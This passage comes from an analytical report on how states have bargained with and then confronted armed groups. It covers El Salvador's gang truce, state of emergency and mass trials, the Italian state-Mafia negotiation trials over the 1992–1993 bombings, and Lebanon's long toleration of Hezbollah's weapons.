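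The prison benefits are the best supported of the government's concessions, because El Faro's documents recorded some of them as guards carried them out. Protection from extradition is harder to prove. Canales's release is consistent with it, as is the trial of Borromeo Henríquez, an MS-13 leader whom the United States indicted in 2020, in El Salvador rather than New York. But a government could also refuse to extradite such men because it feared what they might tell an American court.

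Some statistical evidence supports the claim that gangs held back. In *Miracle or Mirage?* (2020), the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, found that homicides had fallen similarly in places covered by the Territorial Control Plan and places outside it. If the police plan had been the main cause, homicides should have fallen more in the covered places. The Crisis Group thought the gangs had probably decided to kill less, perhaps through an informal understanding with the authorities.

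The gangs may also have kept recorded murders down by hiding bodies, as critics had suspected during the earlier truce. American prosecutors allege that MS-13 leaders promised fewer public murders but kept authorising killings in which members buried the victims. Testimony in El Salvador now supports part of this. Three MS-13 members cooperating with prosecutors admitted that the gang tortured, killed and buried more than 200 people on a wooded estate in Nuevo Cuscatlán between 2013 and 2021, according to Avelar (2026), in *MS-13 gang members say they buried 200 people in Bukele’s political cradle*. Cooperating witnesses have an incentive to tell prosecutors what they want to hear, and the authorities have recovered only 21 bodies and some further remains. Annual recorded homicides fell by more than 2,000 between 2018 and 2021, and 200 victims over nine years at one site would not offset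 that, even if the full number is right. If there were a few dozen such sites, the true fall could be much smaller.

### The weekend of killings in March 2022

The gangs murdered 87 people between 25 and 27 March 2022, 62 of them on 26 March. Many of the victims had no connection to any gang, which suggests the killers cared more about the number of deaths than about who died.

El Faro published recordings that May in which a man it identified as Marroquín talked with an MS-13 member about the massacre. The gang's explanation was that the government had betrayed it by arresting some of its people while they were travelling in an official vehicle. To prove his good faith, the man identified as Marroquín said he had got Canales out of the country. The government did not authenticate the recordings, and the arrests may have been only the last of several grievances. Still, the gang's account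 explains the timing of the massacre better than a war between the gangs would, since both gangs took part and few of the dead were rivals.

Salvadoran prosecutors have since described how MS-13 could kill so many people so quickly. Orellana (2026), in *Finaliza audiencia única abierta contra 485 cabecillas de la MS-13*, reports for the prosecutors' office that under a system of "open valves", leaders announced periods when members had orders to kill supposed traitors, rivals, civilians and security officers. The prosecutors benefit from showing tight central control because they want to convict the leaders of murders that others committed. But their account agrees with the evidence from the 2012 truce that MS-13's leaders could control members on the street.

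### The state of emergency and its results

The Assembly approved a state of emergency on 27 March 2022 and has renewed it ever since. Police no longer had to tell people why they were being arrested or give them a lawyer immediately, and could hold them for 15 days before a hearing instead of three. The Associated Press reported that officials had counted more than 92,480 people imprisoned by July 2026. Amnesty International estimated that 1,650 of every 100,000 people in the country, or about one in 60, were in custody. Dominican Republic Post's *El Salvador holds second mass trial for hundreds of suspected gang members* (2026) describes this as the highest incarceration rate in the world.

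| Year | Official homicides per 100,000 people (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 106 |
| 2016 | 81 |
| 2017 | 60 |
| 2018 | 51 |
| 2019 | 36 |
| 2020 | 20 |
| 2021 | 18 |
| 2022 | 8 |
| 2023 | 2.4 |
| 2024 | 1.9 |

About 85% of the fall in the homicide rate between 2015 and 2024 came before the state of emergency, and more than half came before Bukele took office. But the rate of 18 in 2021 still depended at least partly on gang leaders, who could raise it again within a day. The 2022 crackdown ended their ability to do so. The recent figures are somewhat too low, because the government stopped counting people killed by the security forces and bodies found in hidden graves, but no plausible correction would bring the rate back to its 2021 level.

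These gains have to be weighed against deaths in custody. The Associated Press reported that human rights organisations had documented at least 547 by July 2026. That is about 127 a year, compared with 114 homicides in the whole country in 2024. Many of the dead had never been convicted of a crime. The state was holding so many people that some would have died of illness anyway, but the Salvadoran rights group Cristosal found signs of violence on some of the bodies it investigated.

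Bukele has said that the authorities released 8,000 innocent people, but the number of wrongful arrests is probably much higher. El País reported in March 2026 that more than 33,000 of those arrested were not on police lists of gang members. The police therefore had little on file against more than a third of the people they detained, though some of those detained may still have been gang recruits or collaborators, since no police list covers everyone.

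### The mass trials of 2026

A change to criminal procedure in July 2023 let prosecutors group defendants by gang or territory and try up to 900 at once. The largest case so far against MS-13 opened in April 2026, and 485 alleged leaders followed it by video, most of them from the Terrorism Confinement Centre, a huge prison that Bukele built. Prosecutors charged them with 14,420 crimes committed between 2012 and 2022, including 444 killings, and asked for the maximum sentence for each crime. They played recorded phone calls in which leaders allegedly ordered murders.

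The hearings ended in mid-July without a date for the verdict. On 27 August a prosecutor said the judgment would settle more than 47,420 charges, according to Nederr's *Justicia salvadoreña prepara sentencia a cúpula de Mara Salvatrucha*. The higher figure may count each defendant's part in a crime separately. Within days the court postponed announcing the verdict, according to iefimerida.gr's *Ελ Σαλβαδόρ* (2026). There was still no verdict on 1 December, when a second trial opened against more than 560 alleged leaders of Barrio 18, according to The Straits Times' *El Salvador launches mass trial against 500 alleged Barrio 18 gang leaders* (2026). Prosecutors are trying about 90 of them in absentia, including some who are dead.

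Smaller mass trials have already produced convictions. In November 2025 a court convicted 45 members of Barrio 18 and sentenced one leader to 397 years in prison. In June 2026 judges sentenced another 254 gang members, some to 85 years, according to EFE's *Condenan a 254 pandilleros a penas de 85 años de cárcel* (2026). But Xinhua's *Inicia en El Salvador juicio contra 563 cabecillas de organización criminal* (2026) reports little more than 10,000 convictions by mid-October, four and a half years into the crackdown, or about one for every nine people detained.

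Prosecutors defend the collective format by pointing out that earlier trials convicted only the men who pulled the trigger. Max Muñoz, the prosecutor in the Barrio 18 case, told the court that this time he wanted to convict the leaders who gave the orders. This is a reasonable argument for trying a gang's high command together, since proving who gave orders depends on showing how the whole organisation worked, but it is much weaker for the thousands of ordinary defendants. For *Mass trials without due process in El Salvador*, Avelar (2026) obtained four sealed indictments covering 1,226 people. Prosecutors had charged 1,092 of them only with unlawful association, and defence lawyers described cases built on anonymous accusations and police files they could not properly challenge.

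Bukele has cited the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders as a precedent. But the main Nuremberg tribunal tried 22 defendants, judged each separately and acquitted three. Human Rights Watch's Americas director, Juanita Goebertus, said the Salvadoran hearings were "designed to produce guilty verdicts". Her colleague Juan Pappier said the trials gave "a veneer of legality" to arrests that should never have happened (Alemán and Brigida, 2026, *A mass trial of alleged MS-13 gang members wraps up*).

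Most Salvadorans still support the crackdown. For decades, gangs decided who could enter a neighbourhood and which shopkeepers had to pay them. People there had few practical rights under the old system either, and for many of them the change since 2022 has been an enormous relief. Rights groups do not dispute that the streets are safer, but they object that innocent people are in prison and that a government able to jail anyone without evidence can later use the same power on its opponents. Bukele is running for a third term in February 2027, after his party abolished the limits on re-election.

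El Salvador has also been selective in prosecuting the gang talks. A Salvadoran court sentenced former president Mauricio Funes to 14 years in 2023 for negotiating with the gangs in 2012, while Luna and Marroquín have faced no comparable case in El Salvador. Henríquez, who spoke for MS-13 during the 2012 truce, is now on trial for crimes dating back to that year. These prosecutions give armed groups a reason to be wary of making a deal with a Salvadoran government.

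### Why the state could suddenly crush the gangs

El Salvador had tried crackdowns before 2022. In 2003 the police arrested thousands of suspected gang members, but judges released most of them for lack of evidence. From 2015 the government sent soldiers against the gangs and isolated their leaders, and police killed hundreds of suspects, but the gangs survived.

The largest difference was that the courts no longer restrained the government. On the day it dismissed the attorney general, the Assembly replaced the judges of the Constitutional Chamber, the court that had removed Funes's security minister in 2013. A later law forced older judges throughout the system to retire. Under the state of emergency, police could detain a man because of a tattoo or an anonymous call, and he stayed in prison while his case was pending. Mass imprisonment worked against the gangs even where the evidence was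 bad, because arresting nearly everyone who might belong to a gang left too few people free to collect extortion or guard territory. A government that respected defendants' rights probably could not have done this so fast.

A united command made the policy more effective. Bukele controlled the Assembly, the prosecutors, the police and the army, so a gang could not get one agency to protect it from another. Lessing describes the opposite in Mexico, where authority was fragmented. In December 2022 the government surrounded the city of Soyapango with about 10,000 soldiers and police and searched it for gang members. Unity cannot be the whole explanation, since earlier presidents also commanded the army and police.

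Some people suspect that officials used the talks to learn how the gangs worked. The officials had met the leaders repeatedly and knew which intermediaries carried their orders, which would have helped in the first weeks of the crackdown. But the police had kept files on gang members for years, and many top leaders were already in prison. Precise intelligence also seems unlikely to have been a main cause of the crackdown's results, because the government detained tens of thousands of people missing from its own lists. It would not have needed to do so if it had known exactly whom it wanted.

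The gangs were also easier to destroy than their murder rate made them seem. They had too little drug money to buy many heavy weapons, and they operated in towns that soldiers could reach within hours. Their power came from being able to kill unarmed people, and they put up little organised resistance once the arrests began. Successive governments had tolerated them mainly because the consequences of trying to defeat them seemed too severe, and many of those consequences were legal and political. Bukele reduced them by removing the judges who could have stopped him and by shifting the burden onto the people his police wrongly arrested.

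The gangs seem to have misjudged Bukele's position in March 2022. Killing had brought politicians back to negotiations before, and Jones and Lloyd think the 2015 murders had the same purpose. But Bukele had already won the elections for which he allegedly needed the gangs' help, and he could publicly blame them for the worst weekend of murders in decades. If he had continued the talks, he would have had to defend a deal he had always denied.

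## Court findings on the Italian state and the Mafia bombings of 1992–1993

In 1992 and 1993 the Sicilian Mafia, or Cosa Nostra, murdered two famous magistrates and set off bombs in three Italian cities. Police officers held talks with it during the campaign and later admitted this in court, whereas Bukele still denies the talks in El Salvador. Italian judges then spent ten years deciding whether anyone had committed a crime and whether a minister had given in to the bombers.

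### The bombing campaign

Cosa Nostra had lived alongside the Italian state for more than a century. Giuseppe Pisanu, who chaired parliament's Antimafia Commission, told it in 2013 that this coexistence broke down in the 1980s. Two Palermo magistrates, Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino, helped build a case against 475 alleged mafiosi, who were tried together in the "maxi-trial". On 30 January 1992 Italy's highest court upheld the verdict. Many bosses now faced life in prison, including Cosa Nostra's head, Salvatore Riina, who was in hiding.

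| Date | Attack | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 1992 | Gunmen shoot Salvo Lima, a Sicilian politician who had failed to influence the maxi-trial | 1 |
| 23 May 1992 | A bomb under the motorway at Capaci kills Falcone, his wife and three bodyguards | 5 |
| 19 July 1992 | A car bomb in via D'Amelio, Palermo, kills Borsellino and five police officers | 6 |
| 27 May 1993 | A car bomb explodes near the Uffizi gallery in Florence | 5 |
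| 27 July 1993 | A car bomb explodes in via Palestro, Milan | 5 |
| 28 July 1993 | Car bombs damage two churches in Rome | 0 |
| 23 January 1994 | A bomb meant for Carabinieri at Rome's Olympic stadium fails to go off | 0 |

Four days after the failed attack at the stadium, police arrested Giuseppe and Filippo Graviano, who had organised the mainland bombings. Cosa Nostra has not carried out a comparable attack since.

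The Palermo courts treated Lima's murder as the start of an attempt to intimidate politicians, but Falcone's as revenge. Only part of the campaign was therefore violent lobbying like Escobar's against extradition. Pisanu also suspected that other groups were involved. In 1993 the DIA, Italy's anti-Mafia investigation agency, had described an alliance of mafiosi, Masonic lodges, right-wing extremists and corrupt officials. If some of these people wanted to destabilise the country for their own reasons, concessions to the Mafia might not have satisfied them.

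### Article 41-bis and the list of demands

Article 41-bis of Italy's prison law lets the justice minister suspend the ordinary prison rules for people held for Mafia crimes, for serious reasons of public order and security. The government introduced this power by decree on 8 June 1992, sixteen days after Falcone's murder, and began to use it widely after Borsellino's murder. It sent more than 100 dangerous prisoners to the island prisons of Pianosa and Asinara and put about 400 others under the same regime. These prisoners had few family visits, and guards read their letters.

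A boss in an ordinary prison could still run his clan by sending orders through visitors and other inmates. Isolation prevented this and also gave him a reason to become a state witness, since cooperating was one of the few ways out. Once the maxi-trial sentences were final, bosses had little hope of leaving prison, so the conditions inside mattered more to them.

Riina is supposed to have put his conditions to the state in a written list, the *papello*. They included revising the maxi-trial verdict, abolishing 41-bis, closing the high-security prisons, weakening the laws on Mafia membership and state witnesses, allowing house arrest for prisoners over 70, and making petrol tax-free in Sicily.

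The surviving copy came from Massimo Ciancimino, whose father Vito had been mayor of Palermo. He is a poor witness. Pisanu called him a habitual liar, and in 2018 a court sentenced him to eight years for slandering a former police chief, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Trattativa Stato-mafia*. But two mafiosi who became state witnesses, Giovanni Brusca and Salvatore Cancemi, said Riina had told them about a list. It is therefore fairly likely that Riina made demands of this kind, even if the paper is a forgery.

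### The contacts with Vito Ciancimino

The courts established that after Falcone's murder, Colonel Mario Mori and Captain Giuseppe De Donno approached Vito Ciancimino, who had close ties to Riina's faction. Both officers belonged to the ROS, the organised-crime unit of the Carabinieri (Italy's military police), and their commander, Antonio Subranni, approved the contact. Mori and De Donno asked what it would take to stop the killings. Antonino Cinà, a doctor and mafioso, took the question to Riina and returned with Riina's conditions.

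The officers had no authority to offer anything. According to Blitz Quotidiano, Mori proposed in September 1992 that Luciano Violante, the new chair of the anti-Mafia committee, meet Ciancimino, and Violante later testified that he refused. Pisanu concluded that the officers had sought political backing and, as far as he could establish in his inquiry, never got it. The contacts ended in December 1992, when police arrested Ciancimino.

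The Corte di Cassazione (2023), Italy's highest criminal court, pointed out that the first conversations, in May and June 1992, could not have included an offer to relax 41-bis orders, because the ministry issued those orders only after Borsellino's death in July. According to Pisanu, the Mafia's demands shrank from the full list to a milder version and finally to 41-bis alone.

### Why 334 prison orders lapsed

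In November 1993 Giovanni Conso, justice minister since February, let 334 orders under Article 41-bis expire. He gave two explanations for this, seventeen years apart.

On 3 November 1993 he told a parliamentary committee that he was following a July ruling by the Constitutional Court, which required the ministry to give specific reasons for each prisoner it put under the regime rather than a general justification. In November 2010 he told the anti-Mafia committee that he had chosen not to renew the orders of 140 prisoners and had thereby avoided "new massacres", according to l'Unità (2010). He insisted to prosecutors that he had decided alone and that the decision had nothing to do with any negotiation, Blitz Quotidiano reported. The prosecutors did not believe that he had acted alone and placed him under investigation for making false statements.

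There is good evidence that other officials were involved. According to Blitz Quotidiano, Sebastiano Ardita, a magistrate who had worked in the prison service, testified that its head, Adalberto Capriotti, and the ministry had settled the matter by June 1993, before the formal review of the prisoners' cases. Capriotti had recommended letting orders lapse as "a positive signal of détente".

Some officials disliked the regime anyway. In a memo of 6 March 1993, which the Commissione antimafia (2011) discussed at a hearing, Capriotti's predecessor, Nicolò Amato, had argued against keeping it beyond the emergency. He wrote the memo after Falcone and Borsellino had died but more than two months before the first bomb of 1993. According to defence lawyers in the later trial, President Oscar Luigi Scalfaro and prison chaplains had also pressed for more humane treatment.

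In August 1993 the head of the DIA warned the government in writing that revoking even some of the orders could be the state's "first concrete yielding" to the bombs, according to a passage quoted on the website Homolaicus.

However, the lapse would have been a small concession to Cosa Nostra. Pisanu counted only 23 Sicilian mafiosi among the 334 prisoners, about 7%, and none was a leading figure. The ministry renewed another 232 orders, which covered the more important bosses. Pisanu doubted that the Mafia would have traded an end to the bombings for so little. But he also noticed that the mainland bombings coincided with the expiry dates of three batches of orders, as Blitz Quotidiano reported. He concluded there had been "a tacit and partial understanding" between the two sides. This was his personal view, since the committee never voted on it. Another member went further and accused Scalfaro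 of prompting a strategy of détente, according to a record of the Camera dei deputati, the lower house of parliament.

Conso's explanations are compatible, because a minister who hoped to calm the bombers could have used the Constitutional Court's ruling as a legal reason for his decision. If the account he gave in 2010 is true, the state made a small concession out of fear, and the bombings were threatening enough to cause that fear whether or not anyone had passed him a message. But Conso was 88 by then, and he had an interest in presenting a controversial decision as one that saved lives.

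### The "negotiation" trial

Negotiating with the Mafia is not a crime in Italy, so prosecutors in Palermo charged the bosses with threatening the government and the three officers with helping them. They argued that the officers, by opening a channel to the bosses, encouraged them to blackmail the state, and that Mori then passed on the threat, which eventually reached Conso.

In April 2018 the trial court convicted all three officers. It sentenced Mori and Subranni to twelve years in prison and De Donno to eight. Cinà also received twelve years, and Leoluca Bagarella, Riina's brother-in-law, received 28. Riina had died in 2017. The court acquitted Nicola Mancino, who had been interior minister during most of the campaign, of giving false testimony.

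In September 2021 the appeal court acquitted the officers. It agreed that they had approached the Mafia and that the threat had reached the government, but found that they had wanted to stop the massacres. According to L'Indipendente's *Trattativa Stato-Mafia* (2022), the judges thought the officers had acted to protect the general interest. But the judges called the initiative ill-advised and thought it required a political decision that was not the officers' to make. They upheld Cinà's sentence and reduced Bagarella's by a year.

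The Corte di Cassazione issued the final ruling on 27 April 2023. By then the case against the officers depended on a meeting on 22 October 1993 between Mori, fellow Carabinieri officer Giampaolo Ganzer, and Francesco Di Maggio, the deputy head of the prison service. The appeal judges had inferred that Mori told Di Maggio about the Mafia's demands and a split among its leaders, and that Di Maggio then passed this on to Conso. They described the first step as "highly probable, but no more than that". The Cassazione ruled that a court may not base one inference on another that is uncertain.

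The evidence for each step was also weak. Mori and Ganzer both denied discussing the subject, and Di Maggio had died before the trial. Di Maggio had opposed any relaxation of 41-bis, warned Palermo's prosecutors about Conso's plans and quarrelled with the minister over them, so he was an unlikely messenger. Police and DIA reports from August 1993 already mentioned the split, so Conso could have learned of it without Mori.

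The court therefore reduced the bosses' crime to an attempted threat. The statute of limitations for that offence had expired in January 2015, three years before the first verdict, so the court overturned the convictions of Bagarella and Cinà. Bagarella remained in prison for other crimes. The court acquitted the officers on the ground that they had taken no part in the offence.

| Question | Trial court, 2018 | Appeal court, 2021 | Final ruling, 2023 |
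|---|---|---|---|
| Did officers contact Mafia leaders through Ciancimino? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the bosses commit a crime by threatening the government? | Yes | Yes | Yes, an attempt, but too old to punish |
| Did the officers commit a crime? | Yes | No, they lacked criminal intent | No, they took no part in it |
| Did the state relax 41-bis because of a threat sent through the officers? | Yes | Yes | Not proved |

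The last answer is narrow. Prosecutors had asked for a new trial to establish whether Conso was reacting to a specific message, to the split in the Mafia or simply to the bombings. The court refused because Conso, Di Maggio and Scalfaro were dead and further hearings were unlikely to produce new evidence. It also criticised the lower courts, whose two judgments ran to more than 8,200 pages, for writing history instead of concentrating on the charges.

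A separate part of the case concerned Marcello Dell'Utri, a close associate of Silvio Berlusconi, who became prime minister in May 1994. The appeal court accepted that a mafioso had brought Dell'Utri a threat meant for the new government. It found no proof that Dell'Utri had passed the threat to Berlusconi, and overturned his twelve-year sentence. The Corte di Cassazione confirmed his acquittal in the final ruling. In its press release, the court stressed that Mafia leaders had nevertheless tried to influence three successive governments by threatening more massacres.

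Both sides of the public argument could find support in these rulings. La Repubblica's *La Cassazione cala il sipario sulla trattativa Stato-mafia* (2023) reported that the court had cleared the officers of all remaining suspicion. Relatives of Mafia victims, including Borsellino's brother Salvatore, replied that Mori and De Donno had admitted the contacts in court, according to L'Indipendente (2023). The acquittal means that the prosecutors failed to connect the talks to the minister's decision, but the relatives were right that it does not mean the talks never happened.

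In 2024 prosecutors in Florence were investigating whether Mori had failed to prevent the 1993 bombings, an accusation he rejected. That year the chair of the anti-Mafia committee proposed limiting its work on the massacres to Borsellino's murder. The Movimento Cinque Stelle (2024), an opposition party, called the choice incomprehensible and asked the committee to examine all the bombings of 1992 and 1993.

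### Whether the contacts encouraged more bombs

Within weeks of Falcone's murder, two Carabinieri officers were asking what the Mafia's leaders wanted. Critics argue that the officers taught the Mafia that bombs work. The appeal court acquitted them but believed that their approach had helped turn a general campaign of intimidation into deliberate blackmail. Brusca testified that when the talks stalled in September 1992, Riina told him another "little blow" was needed. The appeal judges also thought the Mafia had killed Borsellino partly to stop him from exposing the contacts.

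A second set of contacts may have influenced the choice of targets. In 1992 Paolo Bellini, a former right-wing extremist working as an informer, discussed the recovery of stolen art with Antonino Gioè, one of Falcone's killers. The Mafia offered artworks in exchange for house arrest for five bosses, but Mori's unit refused. Gioè then hinted at an attack on the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Pisanu believed the idea of attacking Italy's artistic heritage came out of these conversations, which would mean the Mafia learned what the state valued by bargaining with its representatives.

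The officers' contacts with Ciancimino did not start the campaign. Mafia leaders had decided by the end of 1991 to kill Falcone, Borsellino and several politicians, and Lima and Falcone were dead before the officers approached him. The Corte di Cassazione reasoned that nobody can instigate a plan that others are already carrying out. It also found no evidence that the officers had strengthened the bosses' resolve. That settles the criminal charge, but historians can accept a lower standard of proof, and the contacts could have made the bosses somewhat more confident even if nobody can prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

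Defenders of the officers see the contacts as a way to divide the Mafia's leaders and catch the most dangerous ones. The appeal court accepted that this was the officers' plan, and that they hoped to imprison the men behind the massacres even if this indirectly helped a less violent faction around Bernardo Provenzano, another senior boss. Prosecutors in Caltanissetta, who investigated the murders of Falcone and Borsellino, also found no sign that the officers meant to favour Cosa Nostra. They suggested that Riina may have gone from taking part in the talks to being what they were about, according to a report of the Italian Chamber of Deputies.

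The ROS arrested Riina on 15 January 1993, having found him with the help of Baldassare Di Maggio, a mafioso who had begun cooperating with the authorities. Mori had given Ciancimino a map of Palermo on which to mark Riina's hiding place, but police arrested Ciancimino before he could return it. Pisanu's inquiry could not establish whether the talks contributed to the capture. The officers failed to search Riina's house afterwards, which led to suspicions of a deal, but a court acquitted Mori of helping the Mafia by not searching it.

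It is also unclear whether the talks caused the split. The state had responded to the massacres by sending soldiers to Sicily and putting hundreds of the bosses' men in isolation, which gave the bosses other reasons to disagree. Riina's arrest did not stop the violence. Bagarella, Brusca and the Gravianos continued it and killed ten people on the mainland.

It is therefore plausible but unproved that contact encouraged the bombers, and there is less evidence that it helped to defeat them. Two months after the concession of November 1993, the Mafia tried to blow up Carabinieri at the stadium. Gaspare Spatuzza, one of the men involved, testified that the planning had begun in October, so the concession did not provoke the attack, but it also did not lead the bombers to call it off.

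### Why the state kept arresting bosses

No one had promised the Mafia that the arrests would stop, and the people in the talks could not have kept such a promise, because Italian prosecutors are independent of the government and have a constitutional duty to prosecute crimes. A minister who could relax prison conditions still had no power to protect a wanted boss from every prosecutor and police force. The murders of Falcone and Borsellino had also provoked mass protests, which made an open return to coexistence politically impossible.

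The state found it easier to continue the arrests. Mafiosi facing life sentences under 41-bis had a strong reason to cooperate, and their testimony led investigators to others. Each arrest of a leader who favoured bombings also reduced the danger that the next arrest would provoke a bombing. Police caught Bagarella in 1995 and Brusca in 1996. Provenzano, who preferred to keep the organisation quiet, stayed free until 2006.

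Some prosecutors thought officers had deliberately protected Provenzano for that reason. This would have been conditional repression, with the state pursuing the bombers and sparing the faction that avoided massacres. The main episode was a meeting of mafiosi at Mezzojuso in October 1995, where the ROS failed to capture him. The courts acquitted Mori of helping him escape, and that verdict became final in 2017. Provenzano's own caution and police mistakes could also explain his long freedom.

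Pisanu judged that Cosa Nostra had clearly lost its challenge to the state, although it remained embedded in Sicily's economy and politics. Ten years after the bombings, its prisoners were still trying to end the 41-bis prison regime. In July 2002 many of them protested, and Bagarella read out a petition by video link during a court hearing, according to the Camera dei deputati. That same month the Commissione antimafia voted unanimously in favour of making the regime permanent, which parliament did in December.

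## Case history of Hezbollah's arms in Lebanon

Lebanese cabinets openly endorsed Hezbollah's weapons for years, whereas no Italian government would have defended a deal with the Mafia in public. Hezbollah is a Shia Muslim movement that formed in 1982, with Iranian help, to fight Israel's invasion of Lebanon. It has a political party, schools and hospitals, and its armed wing was for a long time stronger than the national army. In August 2025 the cabinet decided to disarm the group, and in March 2026 it banned the group's military activity. In early December 2026 Hezbollah still had weapons, and the army was still avoiding a fight over them.

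### How Hezbollah kept its weapons after the civil war

In October 1989 Lebanese members of parliament met in Taif, Saudi Arabia, and agreed on terms to end the civil war that had begun in 1975. The Taif Agreement required all Lebanese and foreign militias to hand their weapons to the state within six months. Further fighting delayed this until 1991, when a new cabinet set a deadline of 30 April. The main Christian and Druze militias and Amal, the other large Shia militia, gave up their heavy weapons or sold them abroad. Several of their leaders became ministers.

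The Taif Agreement contains no exemption for Hezbollah. But it does call for the liberation of the south from Israel, and Syrian and Lebanese officials relied on that passage to class Hezbollah as a "resistance" movement rather than a militia. Walid Joumblatt, whose own Druze militia had disarmed, rejected that reading in March 2026. He said Taif "ends any armed activity outside the framework of the Lebanese state", according to L'Orient Today's *Government announces 'total ban on any military activity' by Hezbollah* (2026).

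Syria's support mattered most at first. Syria had tens of thousands of soldiers in Lebanon and the final say over who governed the country. Its president, Hafez al-Assad, wanted the Golan Heights back from Israel, and Hezbollah's attacks let him pressure Israel without risking his army. Syria could have suppressed the group. In 1987 its troops had killed more than 20 Hezbollah members in Beirut.

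Israel's occupation gave the exemption a public justification. Israel held much of southern Lebanon until 2000 (Naharnet, *Israel seized more land from neighbors since 2023*, 2026), and many Lebanese who disliked Hezbollah's politics accepted that somebody had to fight there. After Israel left, Hezbollah argued that the occupation continued in the Shebaa Farms, a strip of hillside that the United Nations regards as Syrian. The Lebanese government backed this claim, so the exemption continued after the withdrawal.

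Hezbollah also had a large following. Lebanon divides its parliamentary seats by religious community, and in 2022 Hezbollah and Amal, by then its ally, won all 27 Shia seats. A move against Hezbollah's weapons could look like a move against the whole Shia community, which had been poor and politically weak before the civil war. Iran helped pay for the group's welfare services and its fighters. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said in 2016 that the group's entire budget came from Iran, and US officials later put Iran's support at about $700 million a year. The Lebanese government provided no comparable funding that it could threaten to withhold.

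Syria withdrew its troops in April 2005, after the murder of former prime minister Rafik Hariri set off mass protests. Hezbollah then joined the cabinet for the first time, since it could no longer rely on Syria to block hostile decisions. The government's programme endorsed "the resistance", although the UN Security Council had called in 2004 for all militias in Lebanon to disband.

Even a cabinet that wanted to disarm Hezbollah would have had to rely on the national army, which recruited from every religious community. The army had split during the civil war, when Christian soldiers joined Christian militias and a mostly Muslim faction broke away as the Lebanese Arab Army. The national army's commanders did not want to give an order that might split it again.

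Hezbollah showed limited restraint in return for being tolerated. It mostly used its weapons against Israel and left other parties free to compete for office, but it kept its power to decide when Lebanon went to war. In July 2006 it captured two Israeli soldiers in a cross-border raid without asking the cabinet, and the 34-day war that followed killed more than 1,000 people in Lebanon.

### The fight over the telephone network in May 2008

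After the war, the Hezbollah and Amal ministers resigned from Prime Minister Fouad Siniora's cabinet, which carried on without them. His Western-backed coalition had a majority in parliament. Early on 6 May 2008, the cabinet declared Hezbollah's private telephone network illegal and dismissed the head of security at Beirut airport, whom it considered too close to the group.

The network of buried cables let commanders talk without using lines that Israel could easily tap. Nasrallah called the decision a declaration of war and said Hezbollah would use its weapons to defend its weapons. On 8 May fighters from Hezbollah and its allies attacked their opponents' supporters in west Beirut, and by the next morning they controlled most of it. They shut down a television station belonging to the Hariri family and surrounded the homes of government leaders. Fighting spread to the mountains above the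 city and to Tripoli in the north, and dozens of people died.

The army stayed out of the fighting and took over positions as Hezbollah's men left them. On 10 May it announced that the airport security chief would keep his job and that it would deal with the network without harming the resistance. Four days later the cabinet revoked its own decisions on both matters.

Qatar then brought the two sides to Doha, where they reached an agreement on 21 May. It gave the opposition 11 of the 30 seats in a new cabinet. Lebanon's constitution requires two-thirds of the cabinet to approve major decisions, 20 votes in this case, so the 11 opposition ministers could block such decisions. The government would also fall if more than a third of its ministers resigned. Hezbollah and its allies used this rule in January 2011, when 11 ministers resigned and brought down Saad Hariri's government in a dispute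 over the international tribunal investigating his father's murder.

Hezbollah had wanted to stop one particular policy, and it did not try to run west Beirut after taking it. Its attack resembled the cartel violence that Lessing describes, which is meant to change what officials do while leaving them in office. For years afterwards, ministers knew how the group would respond to a serious move against its weapons, so the peace between Hezbollah and the government after 2008 owed a good deal to fear.

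Hezbollah won, but many Sunni Muslims never forgave it for breaking its promise not to turn its weapons on other Lebanese. The Doha agreement prohibited the use of arms for political gain, though nobody could enforce this. The parties had also agreed to discuss a national defence strategy that would settle the question of Hezbollah's weapons, but years of talks produced nothing. Lebanon's leaders agreed in 2012 to stay out of regional conflicts, yet by the following year Hezbollah was openly fighting for the Assad government in Syria.

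### How Israel came to tolerate Hezbollah's rockets

Israel's own arrangement with Hezbollah rested almost entirely on deterrence. Israel had no Shia voters to worry about and no soldiers who might refuse to fight the group, and it always considered Hezbollah's weapons illegitimate. It left most of them alone because destroying them would have meant a major war.

Israel and Hezbollah had already accepted limits on their fighting in 1996, after an Israeli campaign against the group, under an arrangement that the United States helped to monitor, according to the Center for Israel Education (2026). The limits were meant to protect civilians on both sides of the border, while fighting between soldiers and guerrillas in the occupied zone continued. UN Security Council Resolution 1701, which ended the 2006 war, was more ambitious. It was supposed to keep Hezbollah's forces north of the Litani River,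 about 30 kilometres from the border, but Hezbollah stayed in the south.

Fear kept the border mostly quiet for the next 17 years. Nasrallah said after the war that he would not have ordered the capture of the soldiers if he had known how Israel would respond. Israeli generals threatened to do far more damage to Lebanon next time, and Hezbollah threatened Israeli cities with its rockets. When one side killed members of the other, the response was usually limited. In January 2015 an Israeli air strike in Syria killed six Hezbollah fighters and an Iranian general. Ten days later Hezbollah killed two Israeli soldiers near the border, and both sides stopped there. In 2019 the Israeli army staged an evacuation of soldiers with fake injuries after a missile attack, which made it easier for Hezbollah to consider its retaliation complete.

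This tacit pact limited Hezbollah's use of rockets but not how many it could have. Common estimates put the arsenal at about 15,000 rockets before the 2006 war and between 120,000 and 200,000 by 2023. Israel bombed many weapons shipments on their way through Syria but rarely attacked the stockpiles in Lebanon. In the bargaining models, a state has more reason to attack a group that is growing, but also more reason to hold back if the growth makes war more destructive. Israel seems to have had both reasons at once. Each year of toleration made the next war look worse, which gave Israel a reason to postpone it again.

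Hezbollah broke the pact on 8 October 2023, the day after Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza. It began firing at Israeli positions in support of Hamas and said it would stop only when there was a ceasefire in Gaza. About 60,000 Israelis left their homes near the border. The two sides fought a limited war for 11 months, and Hezbollah's leaders appear to have believed that Israel's fear of their rockets would keep it limited.

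In September 2024 Israel ended its restraint toward Hezbollah. It detonated explosives hidden in thousands of the group's pagers and radios, bombed its missile stores, and killed Nasrallah and much of its military leadership. Israeli ground troops entered Lebanon in early October. Hezbollah fired far fewer rockets than the thousands a day that Israeli planners had feared. The pact had depended on a threat that neither side could test without starting a war, and Hezbollah had overestimated how well its arsenal protected it. Israel had spent years infiltrating the group and preparing for this war.

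### From the 2024 ceasefire to the ban of March 2026

The ceasefire of 27 November 2024 gave Israel 60 days to leave southern Lebanon. The Lebanese army was to deploy there and dismantle Hezbollah's military sites, so that only the state would have weapons, according to L'Orient Today's *Hezbollah disarmament* (2026). Israel withdrew from most of the area by 18 February 2025 but kept several positions and went on bombing what it said were Hezbollah targets.

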